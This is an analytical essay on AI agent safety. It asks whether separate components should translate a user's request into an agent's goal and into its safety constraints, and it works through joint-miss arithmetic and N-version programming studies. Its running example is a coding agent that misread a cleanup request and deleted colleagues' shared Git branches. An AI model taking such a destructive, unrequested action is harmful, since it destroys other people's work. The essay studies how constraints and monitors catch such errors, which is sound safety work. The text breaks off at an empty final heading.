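# Should the component that specifies an agent's goal also write its safety constraints?

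## How a request becomes a goal and a set of constraints

An AI agent is a program that carries out tasks by taking actions, such as running commands, editing files or moving a robot. Most current agents are built around a large language model, and people give them tasks in ordinary language. Before the agent can act, a goal translator must turn the request into a goal, which specifies the outcome to pursue, and a constraint translator must turn it into constraints, which specify what the agent must not do along the way. One language model can do both jobs in a single step, or two components can do them separately. The choice matters most when the goal translator misunderstands the user, because the constraints are then the remaining protection, and they may contain the same mistake if they come from the same source.

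In a case from the incident log of a commercial coding agent, a programmer typed "clean up old branches." A branch is a named line of work in Git, the most common system for tracking versions of software. The programmer meant only local branches, which are stored on their own machine. The goal translator also included remote branches, which are stored on a server the whole team shares, so the agent deleted colleagues' branches too.

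### What the translators write

The loosest form of goal is a task description, which restates the request in words for another language model to act on. A plan is more definite. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a finite sequence of actions from the agent's set of tools. Often the translator writes only a planning problem, and a conventional planning program searches for the steps. The standard language for such problems is PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language. A PDDL domain file lists the possible actions with their preconditions and effects. A problem file lists the objects, the facts that hold at the start and the facts that must hold at the end.

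In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error, the goal is a reward function, a rule that scores each action in each situation. Language models can now write these functions. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (Cardenoso and Caarls, 2025) describes LEARN-Opt, a system that starts from a text about a machine and its task. Language models write a batch of candidate reward functions, and the system trains an agent on each and keeps the candidate whose agent performs best. The average candidate failed, so the method needs several runs. LEARN-Opt also derives its measures of success from the same text, with no human definition of success, so the same misreading of the text can affect both the reward function and the test of it.

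A constraint can be written as a cost function, which mirrors a reward function and gives a positive number to each violation, or in ordinary language. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Natural Language Constraints*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2021) collected more than 3,000 written constraints for simulated agents. These include limits on how often the agent may enter a dangerous area, minimum distances, and rules that depend on the past, such as "Make sure you don't walk on water after walking on grass". They distinguish constraints from instructions because an instruction specifies what to do and a constraint specifies only what not to do.

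A rule in temporal logic, a notation for statements about order in time, can require that authentication come before any access to data. A checker tests the agent's sequence of actions against the rule. A permission policy is a machine-checkable list of the actions an agent may take for one task. AgentSpec is the most similar of the systems that Dantas and colleagues review. It is a small language for rules that block, log or redirect an agent's action just before it happens.

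The table gives each form for the branch request, first under the programmer's intended reading and then under the wrong one. A commit is a saved change, and "main" is the branch that holds the official version. The 90-day figure is a guess at what "old" means.

| Form | Local branches only | Local and remote branches |
|---|---|---|
| Task description | Delete branches on this machine with no commit in 90 days | Delete branches with no commit in 90 days, here and on the server |
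| Planning goal | Every old branch is gone from the machine | Every old branch is gone from the machine and the server |
| Reward function | +1 for each old local branch removed | +1 for each old branch removed, wherever it is |
| Cost function | 1 for any change on the server | 1 for deleting main or a branch with recent commits |
| Temporal rule | Never delete anything on the server | Never delete a branch before checking the date of its last commit |
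| Permission policy | Allow local deletion; deny every change to the server | Allow local and remote deletion; deny deletion of main and of recent branches |

The constraints in the right-hand column allow all the unwanted deletions. But a reviewer who had not spoken to the programmer might well approve the constraints, because they protect the main branch and recent work.

### The constrained decision problem

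Reinforcement learning has a standard way of combining a goal with a constraint. Let s be the state of the world, a an action and π the agent's policy, meaning its rule for choosing actions. R is the reward function and C the cost function. A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 makes later steps count for less, and E stands for the average over everything that might happen under the policy. The problem is then to choose π so as to

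maximise E[ Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ) ]

subject to E[ Σₜ γᵗ C(sₜ, aₜ) ] ≤ h,

where h is the highest expected cost that the designer will accept. In the version that Yang and colleagues use, both C and h depend on the text of the constraint, so the constraint translator has to recover what counts as a violation and also how much of it is tolerable. With several constraints, each gets its own cost function and threshold. Chua, Wang and Yao (2025), in *Learning Natural Language Constraints for Safe Reinforcement Learning of Language Agents*, write the problem this way and describe the translation step as a mapping from a rule such as "Do not reveal private data" to a cost function.

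The threshold h applies to the average cost across runs. Suppose the cost is 1 if the agent deletes anything on the server, ignore discounting, and set h at 0.1. A policy that wipes remote branches in one run out of ten satisfies the constraint. *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (Xue, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) uses the strict form, in which the total cost must be zero. Since costs are never negative, an expected cost of zero rules out a violation in any run with nonzero probability.

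A veto enforces the strict form by checking each action and letting it proceed only if the constraints allow it, regardless of the goal. Suppose the goal translator has misread the branch request and the agent tries to delete a remote branch. A policy that denies every change to the server blocks the deletion, but the policy in the right-hand column of the table allows it. This second outcome is a joint miss, in which the goal is wrong and the constraints fail to stop the resulting action. The opposite error is a false block, in which a constraint stops something the user wanted, as a ban on all deletion would here. An agent that keeps running into vetoes may also never finish its task.

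Designers can also put the safety terms inside the reward. In *The End of Reward Engineering*, a position paper, Su, Sun and Yu (2026) describe the usual hand-built reward as a weighted sum of task completion and a penalty for collisions. They argue that language models should instead write rewards from instructions such as "minimize collisions while maximizing throughput", which put the goal and the prohibition in one sentence. They propose experiments but report none. Yang and colleagues discuss an earlier, working system by Prakash and colleagues that learned to detect violations of a written constraint and converted them into negative rewards.

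Unlike a constraint, a penalty inside the reward can be outweighed by other rewards. If each deleted branch earns 1 point and each remote deletion loses half a point, the agent still gains by deleting remote branches. A penalty of 5 points deters it only until some remote deletion earns more than 5. Yang and colleagues point out that very large penalties can destabilise training and leave an agent that does not move. For the question of separation, the main difficulty with a weighted sum is that whoever writes the reward also sets the penalties, which leaves no constraint for anyone else to write or inspect.

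### Four arrangements

In the simplest arrangement, a single call to one model produces both the goal and the constraints. The model writes the goal first, so its interpretation of "branches" is already in the text when it writes the constraints. Chua and colleagues describe a counterpart that doesn't use prompting, in which one learner infers the reward function and the constraint functions at the same time from examples of good and bad behaviour.

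One model can also write the goal and the constraints in separate calls. The second call can include the request without the goal from the first, which prevents direct copying, but both calls still share the model's habits. Vaccarino, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis*, had Claude Sonnet 4.6 translate 500 logic problems three times each. The model got about 23 per cent of them wrong on a single try, yet the three attempts disagreed on only 7 problems, so nearly all of its errors recurred every time. Those calls used the same prompt, and a prompt that asks for prohibitions might produce more variety than repeating the same translation request.

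Using a separate call to check a translation is similar to using one to write the constraints, and the evidence on it is weak but not encouraging. Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, used the small model GPT-4.1-mini to write planning problems and, in another call, to criticise them. They checked 24 outputs by hand and found that the critic had accepted 3 of the 7 unfaithful translations and rejected 8 of the 17 faithful ones.

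If one model writes the goal and a different model writes the constraints, the two may differ in training data, maker or size, but both still work from the same request. Su and colleagues propose something similar, with a second language model as a "reward critic" that checks generated rewards for safety violations.

In the last arrangement, the constraints come from somewhere other than the request, such as an organisation's standing rules, the access rights on an account, or a safety rule written before the task existed. A team rule that agents never delete anything on the shared server would have saved the branches without anyone having to interpret "clean up". A language model may still translate the rule into a constraint. In the system that Xue and colleagues built, a model receives a description of the task, a written safety rule, and an instruction to be stricter than the rule, and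 it returns a cost function. The model does not write the reward. The system then tests the function on recorded data. The function must flag every one of a small set of known unsafe cases (at most 100, where any exist). As a check on false blocks, the share of safe cases that it flags must also fall within a preset range. If the function fails, the system sends the results back to the model for another attempt.

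### Misreadings, slips and ambiguous requests

*SokoBench* (2026), a test built on the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, reports two kinds of faulty PDDL from the model GPT-5-mini. Some files contained syntax errors, and the solver returned an error message. Others were valid but described a different puzzle from the one on the board.

A syntax error is a coding slip that usually triggers an error message. The translator may have interpreted the request correctly but written it down badly. A misreading is a well-formed translation that does not match what the user meant, and it triggers no error message. A planning program will find a correct plan for deleting remote branches as readily as for deleting local ones. The distinction is not exact, because a slip can also run without error. For example, a reversed comparison sign would delete the new branches and keep the old ones.

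Vaccarino and colleagues measured how much error messages help by letting models repair only the translations that had failed to run. Accuracy rose by 10.7 percentage points in constraint programming, where the task is to state a puzzle or scheduling problem for a solver. It did not change in logic and planning, because nearly all the wrong translations there ran without errors.

Ambiguity is a property of the request. Su and colleagues give the example "agents should cooperate", which could mean sharing resources, keeping out of each other's way or actively helping. They expect different models, or one model with different prompts, to write substantially different rewards from it. The branch request is ambiguous in the same way, and the goal translator misread it by choosing the wrong meaning. But a translator can also misread a clear request. A second translator may read a clear request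 correctly, but it would also have to guess at the meaning of an ambiguous one.

### How often translation goes wrong

In a review of 38 studies, Dantas and colleagues reported that 24.8 to 34.2 per cent of translations from natural language into PDDL were semantically correct. Both figures come from one benchmark, Planetarium. The lower figure is for GPT-4o without extra training, and the higher is for the best model with extra training for the task. The reviewers graded the certainty of this range "Very Low", their lowest grade, which means that further studies would probably find substantially different numbers.

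*Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark for catching translations that run but are wrong. Its program turns each problem file into a graph of objects and facts, adds to the goal any fact that must hold whenever the goal does, and checks whether the generated graph matches the reference graph, ignoring object names. Of GPT-4o's translations, 96.1 per cent parsed, 94.4 per cent had a solution and 24.8 per cent were correct, so about 70 per cent would have run but solved the wrong problem. Two groups repeated the test in 2026 on samples of the same benchmark.

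| Model | Correct at first attempt | Tested by |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 24.8% | Zuo and colleagues |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 15.2% | Vaccarino and colleagues |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 18.3% | Rosa and colleagues |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 58.0% | Vaccarino and colleagues |
| Gemma 4 31B | 61.2% | Vaccarino and colleagues |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79.7% | Vaccarino and colleagues |
| GPT-5.5 | 93.2% | Rosa and colleagues |
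| Claude Opus 4.7 | 96.7% | Rosa and colleagues |

Sonnet's score is better than it looks, because Vaccarino and colleagues found that half of the benchmark's texts about a floor-painting robot contradict their own answer key. Only 242 of the 300 problems in their sample had a reachable answer, and Sonnet got 239 of those right. The faulty texts make up about 19 per cent of the full test set, too few to explain GPT-4o's score. The two re-tests are not fully consistent. Rosa and colleagues used about 60 problems, a third of them on floor painting, and if half of those were faulty, no model should have scored above about 83 per cent. Their sample presumably contained few of the faulty texts.

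The survey's range therefore fits a strong model of 2024. It is too high for the two weakest models in the 2026 re-tests, and it does not fit the better current models, at least on short, self-contained planning texts. Other target languages remain harder. In constraint programming, Sonnet 4.6 reached the right answer on 40.4 per cent of one benchmark and 61.6 per cent of another, although many of the failures were slips that stopped the program from running. On planning problems with time and numbers, the first attempts of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 matched the reference exactly in 6.7 and 23.3 per cent of cases respectively. That comparison is strict, and Rosa and colleagues warn that a file can be a faithful translation without matching the reference.

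There are fewer figures for constraints. Dantas and colleagues report that leading models translating into temporal logic write well-formed formulas more than 90 per cent of the time but often fail to capture the intended property. They found no study with a semantic error rate below 10 per cent in open-ended domains. A checker that uses a wrong formula can approve an unsafe plan.

None of these tests uses requests like the programmer's. Rosa and colleagues note that benchmark texts are fairly formal and already close to the structure of the file the model has to write. Even Planetarium's vaguer texts, such as an instruction to make a tower of a given height, specify what would count as success. "Clean up old branches" does not specify which branches, how old, or on which machine. A model that translates 97 per cent of block-stacking problems correctly would still have to get that information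 from outside the request.

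## How much a second translator can catch: the arithmetic

When a goal translator misreads a request, constraints from a second translator may stop the resulting action. The constraints are adequate for a request if they would stop the harmful action that misreading it would cause. Every request then falls into one of four cases, depending on whether the goal translator misreads it and whether the constraints are adequate.

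| | Adequate constraints | Inadequate constraints |
|---|---|---|
| Correct goal | The task goes ahead or meets a false block | The task goes ahead or meets a false block; the gap in the constraints does no harm |
| Misread goal | The veto stops the action | Joint miss: the harmful action goes ahead |

A misreading does harm only when both translators miss it. The drawback is false blocks, which affect users whose requests the goal translator got right. In *Assessing asymmetric fault-tolerant software*, Popov and Strigini (2010) list much the same outcomes for a program paired with a checker. They remark that designers of checkers for safety and security may accept frequent false alarms to miss fewer errors.

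### The joint-miss formula

Let p₁ be the probability that the goal translator misreads a request, and p₂ the probability that the constraints are inadequate. If the two errors were independent, the probability J of a joint miss would be p₁ times p₂. To allow for dependence, let r be the error correlation, meaning the ordinary correlation between two variables that equal 1 when a translator errs and 0 when it does not. Then

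J = p₁p₂ + r √(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂)).

The square roots are the standard deviations of the two variables, so everything after p₁p₂ is their covariance. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use this formula for two language models that judge the same claims, where the counterpart of a joint miss is a false claim that both models accept. They also give the limits

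max(0, p₁ + p₂ − 1) ≤ J ≤ min(p₁, p₂).

The upper limit holds because two translators cannot fail together more often than the more reliable one fails at all.

Suppose the goal translator misreads 10 per cent of requests and the constraints are inadequate for 20 per cent. If the two failures are uncorrelated (r = 0), the probability that both occur, J, is 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.02, so the constraints catch 80 per cent of the misreadings. With r = 0.3, J is 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.056, and they catch 44 per cent. J can be at most 0.10, in which case they catch none.

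That limit corresponds to r = 0.67 rather than 1, because two translators with different error rates cannot have perfectly correlated errors. The maximum depends on the rates, so an r measured for one pair of translators does not transfer well to another. If the goal translator misread only 3 per cent of requests and p₂ stayed at 20 per cent, r could not exceed 0.35. At an r of 0.3, the constraints would then catch about 12 per cent of the misreadings. For this reason, Gorbett and colleagues also report r as a fraction of its maximum.

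### Accuracy against independence

A developer may have to choose between a weaker constraint translator that makes different mistakes and a stronger one that makes similar mistakes. We can compare some candidates while keeping the goal translator at 10 per cent.

| Inadequate constraints (p₂) | Error correlation (r) | Joint miss (J) | Misreadings caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0 | 0.020 | 80% |
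| 0.20 | 0.3 | 0.056 | 44% |
| 0.10 | 0.4 | 0.046 | 54% |
| 0.10 | 0 | 0.010 | 90% |

The translator with p₂ = 0.10 and r = 0.4 gives a lower joint error than the one with p₂ = 0.20 and r = 0.3, even though its errors are more correlated with the goal translator's. It would keep this advantage until its correlation reached 0.51. If the weaker translator's errors were fully independent, however, the stronger one would need a correlation below 0.11 to do better. Full independence would therefore justify accepting twice the error rate, but a modest reduction in correlation does not. In tests by Gorbett and colleagues, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation but reduced joint error by only about one percentage point.

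The engineering review *Modelling software design diversity* gives the same warning about programs. A second development method may produce programs that fail mostly on different inputs from the first method's, yet fail so often that the mixed pair does worse than two programs built by the better method. But two mediocre methods with very different weaknesses can beat any pairing of the two best ones, so the choice depends on how much the methods' failures overlap as well as on their error rates.

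### Why translators that never communicate fail together

Two translators' errors may not be independent, even if neither sees the other's work. Software engineers once proposed a similar safeguard, in which separate teams would write the same program so that one version would work where another failed. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed that isolating the teams is not enough to make their errors independent.

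Their argument carries over to translators. Let θ(x) be the difficulty of request x, meaning the probability that a translator picked at random from some population misreads it. Pick two translators separately. For a given request their errors are independent, so both err with probability θ(x)². Averaged over all requests, the probability that both err is

E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

The squared average is the value expected under independence. The variance is added to it, and is positive unless all requests are equally hard.

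Suppose 80 per cent of requests are clear and 20 per cent are ambiguous, and each translator misreads 2 per cent of the clear ones and 42 per cent of the ambiguous ones. Each translator's overall error rate is then 0.8 × 0.02 + 0.2 × 0.42 = 10 per cent. If their errors are independent within each group, both err on 0.8 × 0.02² + 0.2 × 0.42² = 3.56 per cent of requests, compared with 1 per cent if their errors were independent across all requests. The joint-miss formula gives r = 0.0256 / 0.09, or about 0.28. A correlation close to the 0.3 used above can therefore arise without any communication between the translators, because some requests are harder than others.

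A misreading by the goal translator is evidence that the request is ambiguous, and raises the probability of that from 20 per cent to 84 per cent. The constraint translator is then far more likely to fail as well.

In this example, 99 per cent of the joint errors fall on ambiguous requests. If better training removed every error on clear requests, each translator's error rate would fall from 10 to 8.4 per cent, but the joint rate would fall only from 3.56 to 3.53 per cent. A developer who watched the individual error rates would see an improvement that gave users almost no extra protection.

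Eckhardt and Lee point out that a low error rate doesn't show that programs fail independently, because the dependence comes from how much difficulty varies between inputs. When errors are rare and concentrated on a few inputs, two programs can fail together far more often than independence predicts. *Modelling software design diversity* gives a made-up example in which single programs fail on 0.58 per cent of inputs and both programs in a pair fail on 0.37 per cent, about 110 times the rate that independence predicts.

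A second call to the same language model can catch even fewer errors. If the model always translates a given request the same way, the request's difficulty θ is either 0 or 1 for that model. Then θ² equals θ, so the joint error rate equals the single error rate and the second call catches nothing. Claude Sonnet 4.6 came close to this when Vaccarino and colleagues had it repeat the same logic translations.

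### Translators that find different requests hard

Eckhardt and Lee assumed that both programs come from the same population. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, let the two development methods differ, so that each has its own difficulty function. For a goal translator with difficulty θ_G and a constraint translator with difficulty θ_C, the joint error rate becomes

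E[θ_G θ_C] = E[θ_G] E[θ_C] + Cov(θ_G, θ_C).

Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative, and it is zero whenever one of the two translators finds all requests equally hard. The goal translator in the example misreads 2 per cent of clear requests and 42 per cent of ambiguous ones. If it is paired with a constraint translator that fails on 10 per cent of both kinds, the joint failure rate drops from 3.56 to 1 per cent, although each translator still fails on 10 per cent of requests overall. If the constraint translator instead fails on 11 per cent of clear requests and 6 per cent of ambiguous ones, the joint rate is 0.68 per cent, which is lower than the 1 per cent that independent failures would give.

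That constraint translator has to perform well on the requests that are hard for the goal translator. A different model reading the same ambiguous sentence is unlikely to do so. A component that uses information outside the sentence, such as the team rule about the shared server, has a better chance.

Biased errors can also prevent joint failures. Bishop (1995), in *Review of Software Design Diversity*, describes pairs of faults in two reactor-protection programs that never caused a joint failure, because one fault could only produce a wrong 1 and the other only a wrong 0. The equivalent for an agent is a constraint translator that always errs towards forbidding when unsure, so that its mistakes are false blocks. However, *Modelling software design diversity* is sceptical that anyone could justify assuming negatively correlated failures in a real project, and a language model's tendency towards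 strictness would likewise need to be tested rather than assumed.

Littlewood and Miller proved that if a pair of programs from method A has the same expected joint failure rate as a pair from method B, then a pair with one program from each method has an expected joint failure rate that is no higher. *When does 'Diversity' in Development Reduce Common Failures?* (Salako and Strigini, 2013) extended this result. So even a developer who knows little about two models should use one of each if they seem equally suitable for both jobs.

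Salako and Strigini also drop the assumption that the two developments are isolated. Anything uncertain that affects both, such as a correction to the specification or a common set of tests, can add another covariance term to the joint failure rate. Two translators also have shared influences, such as a project note that both read.

If two translators work independently and each misreads an ambiguous request 42 per cent of the time without a note, both misread it 17.6 per cent of the time. Suppose both are then given the same note, which is accurate nine times in ten, and each errs 5 per cent of the time with an accurate note and 90 per cent with a wrong one. Both then misread the request 8.3 per cent of the time. The shared note makes their errors more correlated but still halves the joint rate. With two equally reliable notes, written independently, the joint rate would be 1.8 per cent.

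Salako and Strigini's theorems lead us to expect this pattern. For two processes of the same kind, replacing a shared influence with two independent ones never increases the expected joint failure rate. Removing the influence without replacing it could increase that rate, because the influence may also have been preventing errors.

### The price of false blocks

Let H be the cost of a harmful action that goes ahead and B the cost of a blocked task, both measured against a task done properly. Let f be the share of correctly read requests that the constraints block. The simplest comparison is with a single translator whose constraints repeat all its misreadings and never block its own goal. Its expected cost per request is p₁H. With a separate constraint translator the expected cost is

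J·H + (p₁ − J)·B + f(1 − p₁)·B.

The middle term is there because a user whose misread request meets a veto is spared the harm but still has an undone task. Separation pays if

H / B > 1 + f(1 − p₁) / (p₁ − J).

If p₁ = 0.10, p₂ = 0.20 and f = 0.05, false blocks hit 4.5 per cent of all requests. For a separate constraint translator to be worthwhile, the harm must then be at least 1.56 times as bad as a blocked task if the correlation r is 0, and at least 2.02 times as bad if r is 0.3. Deleting colleagues' branches is surely more than twice as bad as leaving old ones in place for another day. But an agent that sorts a list in the wrong order has only failed at the task, and for work like that a separate constraint translator is a net loss at any correlation.

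The thresholds are low partly because the comparison counts no benefit from the single translator's own constraints. Suppose instead that those constraints catch a fifth of its misreadings and block 1 per cent of correctly read requests. A separate translator with r = 0.3 is then the better choice only if harm is at least 2.5 times as bad as a blocked task.

Better goal translators raise the threshold further, because they leave fewer misreadings to catch and more correct goals to block. If p₁ falls to 0.03 and the constraints still catch 80 per cent of misreadings, the threshold against the original single translator rises from 1.56 to 3.0. If the constraints catch 44 per cent, it rises from 2.02 to 4.7.

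Stricter constraints have the same problem. Suppose that tightening them halves p₂ to 0.10 but triples the false-block rate to 15 per cent, with r still at 0.3. Joint misses fall from 5.6 to 3.7 per cent of requests, while false blocks rise from 4.5 to 13.5 per cent. Tightening is then worthwhile only if harm is at least 5.7 times as bad as a blocked task, whereas the threshold for the looser constraints was about twice as bad.

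Engineers face this trade-off when they add monitors to aircraft systems. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) expresses the risk of such a system as the rate of missed failures times the harm each causes, plus the rate of false alarms times the harm each causes. The paper discusses an Airbus A340 that lost two engines over Europe in 2005 because the tanks supplying them had run dry, although other tanks still held plenty of fuel. An independent monitor tracked the fuel level, but the aircraft's warning computer ignored the monitor's alarm unless both main fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby think the designers probably did this to avoid false alarms.

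How much harm a false alarm does depends on what it triggers. Littlewood and Rushby expect a fuel alarm to do little more than prompt the pilots to begin a troubleshooting procedure. On an Airbus A300 in 1997, a mistaken alarm triggered an automatic reset of part of the electronics. For an AI agent, B is small if a veto leads to a short question to the user, and large if it makes the agent abandon a long task halfway through.

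Littlewood and Rushby also show how to avoid estimating a correlation, by replacing the monitor's failure rate with the probability that the monitor has any relevant fault. Once both numbers are known, multiplying that probability by the main system's failure rate gives an upper bound on the rate of missed failures, because a monitor without faults catches every failure. The method needs a monitor simple enough that it could believably have no faults. A fixed rule that denies every change to the server might qualify, but a language model that writes new constraints for each request would not, because it would have to interpret every request correctly. Even for simple monitors, Littlewood and Rushby add a separate term for whatever the main system and the monitor share, which in their analysis of reactor shutdown systems includes requirements that both misinterpret.

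### A goal and a constraint are different outputs

The Eckhardt-Lee and Littlewood-Miller models describe two programs that do the same job. A goal translator and a constraint translator do different jobs, so even correct constraints catch a misreading of the goal only if it leads to an action that they forbid.

Suppose the programmer's constraint translator correctly writes "deny every change to the server". This stops a goal translator that has included remote branches, but not one that reads "old" as 30 days when the programmer meant 90 and so deletes local branches that were still in use. The second case is a joint miss even though the constraint translator made no mistake. Popov and Strigini call a checker partial if its own specification leaves some errors undetected. Their example is a checker for a sine program that tests only whether the answer is too high, so even a flawless version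 would pass many wrong answers.

For an agent, then, p₂ has to include gaps that would remain however carefully the second translator read the request. Suppose only 60 per cent of harmful misreadings lead to actions that a well-written constraint would forbid, and the earlier figures apply to those. The share of all harmful misreadings caught then falls from 80 to 48 per cent with r = 0, and from 44 to 26 per cent with r = 0.3. In this example, the limited reach of the constraints lowers the share caught about as much as a correlation of 0.3 does.

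The difference in outputs can also help, because a constraint translator may misread the request in its own way and still forbid the harmful action. If it wrongly concludes that the programmer wants to delete only branches whose work is already in main, its constraints will protect many of the colleagues' branches. So the correlation between two translators' reading errors is only a rough guide to the correlation between their misses, though it is easier to measure.

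How much the constraints catch also depends on which mistakes the goal translator makes. Popov and Strigini show that changing the main program can in principle move a checker's catch rate anywhere between 0 and 100 per cent. An upgraded goal translator could therefore misread fewer requests but cause more harm, if the upgrade removes misreadings that the constraints used to catch and introduces a few that they miss.

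The formula also treats each request as a single event, but an agent takes many actions. After a veto, it may try another way to reach the same misread goal, and the constraints have to stop every harmful attempt, so the figures above are too optimistic. They are too pessimistic in another respect, because constraints can also stop harm that involves no misreading, such as a destructive shortcut towards a correct goal.

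All these probabilities are averages, and a particular pair of translators may do much better or worse. *Modelling software design diversity* concludes that engineers have to measure the dependence between failures rather than assume it. Measuring is slow when the target failure rate is low. To be 99 per cent confident that a system fails on no more than one input in a thousand, a tester needs about 4,600 representative inputs in a row without a failure. For an agent, that means 4,600 realistic requests without a joint miss, and someone has to know what the user meant by each one.

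## N-version programming: independent readers of one specification

Programmers also turn written text into something a machine can execute, and software engineers have measured how often different programmers' mistakes coincide. In N-version programming, the safeguard that Eckhardt and Lee analysed, several people or teams each write a program from the same specification without communicating. The versions run on the same inputs, and a voting routine passes on the output that most of them produce. Liming Chen and Algirdas Avizienis proposed the method in 1978 as a software counterpart to redundant hardware.

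The method assumes that separately written programs fail independently. Under this assumption, if each of three versions fails on one input in a thousand, at least two fail together on about three inputs in a million. Some advocates concluded that developers could test each version less thoroughly, and someone suggested buying versions by mail order from hobbyists.

Systems with two versions have no majority to follow when the versions disagree. On the Airbus A310, two programs control the slats and flaps, and the system disconnects if their outputs stay too far apart. In a railway system around Gothenburg, Sweden, the signals turn red when two programs disagree. These designs are closer to a veto than to a majority vote, because a disagreement stops the action.

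### The Knight-Leveson experiment

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested the assumption with 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine. Each student wrote a Pascal program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The program checks fifteen conditions, most of them geometric, such as whether a set of points fits inside a circle of a given radius.

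Knight and Leveson rewrote the specification to remove ambiguities that an earlier experiment had exposed. They told the students not to discuss the work. Students could email questions, and if a question revealed a general flaw in the specification, everyone received the answer. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, so that the tests would not filter out shared faults. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and counted a failure whenever any of a program's 241 outputs differed from that of a trusted reference program.

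Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9 per cent of inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two inputs. *Reliability via N-version programming?* (The Shape of Code, 2026) calculates that if the programs failed independently, two or more would be expected to fail together on only 127 inputs. The shared faults that Knight and Leveson found in a first analysis all involved programs from both universities, so a common teacher or classroom does not explain them.

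The share of one program's failures that another could have caught depended heavily on the pair. Version 7, from Virginia, failed on 71 inputs, and versions 12 and 14, from Irvine, failed on all of them. Version 12 would have been useless as a check on version 7, even though it was right 99.96 per cent of the time. Version 16, also from Irvine, failed on 62 inputs but on none of those 71, so it would have caught all of version 7's failures. Version 3 failed on 325 of the 936 inputs that defeated version 20, compared with about two expected if their failures were independent. By the joint-miss formula, the error correlation between the two is only 0.22, yet version 3 would have missed 35 per cent of version 20's failures.

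Some of the shared faults came from gaps in knowledge. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles when the specification asked them to compare the angles. The two comparisons are equivalent in exact arithmetic but can differ when a computer rounds. More than one programmer forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees, as well as when it is zero. This mistake made one program fail 231 times and a second program fail 37 times, and whenever the second failed, the first did too.

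In *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*, Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) traced the failures to the code. Some programmers had made the same logical error in a difficult part of the problem. Others had made apparently different errors that still caused failures on the same inputs, because certain special cases cause trouble in several parts of the solution. A constraint translator could likewise fail alongside the goal translator without repeating its mistake. The goal translator might include remote branches because it misread "branches", while the constraint translator leaves the server unprotected because it assumes the programmer works alone.

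### The critics and the reply

Avizienis and three of his former students, John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph, argued that Knight and Leveson's experiment had not tested N-version programming. They considered it a casual classroom exercise, with students, a small problem and too little testing. Avizienis (1990), in *Software Fault Tolerance*, describes a development process with diversity requirements, communication protocols and rules that isolate the teams. The critics pointed to their own flight-control experiment at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), in which six teams used six programming languages. The teams removed 82 faults before acceptance, and only one pair of these was identical.

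In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that two programs can fail together without containing identical faults, and that the UCLA team had published no test of whether failures were independent. The UCLA specification ran to 64 pages and prescribed algorithms and variables, which left the teams little room to differ. Knight and Leveson's specification was six pages and let the programmers choose the algorithms. A NASA-led group that included Kelly later tested twenty programs written by a method close to UCLA's, and also rejected the hypothesis that failures were independent.

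The reply also contains figures that favour the method. In the 1986 experiment, a single program failed on average on about 700 inputs in a million, while a group of three with voting failed on about 40. If the programs had failed independently, the group would have failed on roughly one. Voting therefore helped a great deal, but far less than the theory predicted. *Modelling software design diversity* similarly finds clear evidence of some gain in the wider literature, but no agreement about its size.

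The critics' point about testing has some support. *Experiments in fault tolerant software reliability* reports 61 distinct faults across twenty programs, seven of which occurred in more than one program. Most of the seven were trivial, and proper testing would have found them easily. The two difficult ones came from ambiguities in the specification. But Knight and Leveson cite a study by Shimeall and Leveson in which extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults that caused correlated failures.

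Knight and Leveson believed that none of the shared faults in their experiment came from ambiguity in the specification. That is plausible, since they had already corrected it once and then answered questions about it. A request to an AI agent usually isn't corrected or clarified in this way.

### The same specification, given to coding agents

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers. They used five agent systems, including Claude Code and OpenAI Codex, with 23 language models between them, and asked each model to write the program in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 runs, 48 produced a program that passed 200 random tests. Of the other 21, 12 delivered no usable program, five produced a program that crashed and four produced one that gave a wrong answer. They then ran the 48 programs on a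 million random inputs and checked the outputs against those of a new reference program.

| | Students, 1986 | Coding agents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Programs tested | 27 | 48 |
| Programs that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Mean failures per program | 702 | 387 |
| Failures of the worst program | 9,656 | 10,469 |
| Inputs on which two or more failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| Number expected under independence | 127 | 115.36 |

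The agents' programs failed together 3.7 times as often as they would have if their failures were independent, compared with about ten times for the students' programs. The 3.7 figure understates the dependence, because the worst program alone accounts for most of the 115 coincident failures expected by chance. The Rust programs had 419 coincident failures, compared with 4.9 expected by chance, and the Pascal programs had 419, compared with 2.7 expected.

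Programs often failed on exactly the same inputs even when they were written in different languages or came from different agent systems. Among pairs in which both programs failed at least once, this happened in 81 of 146 pairs in different languages, 87 of 158 pairs from different agent systems, and 34 of 52 pairs from the same system.

### A hard passage and an ambiguous one

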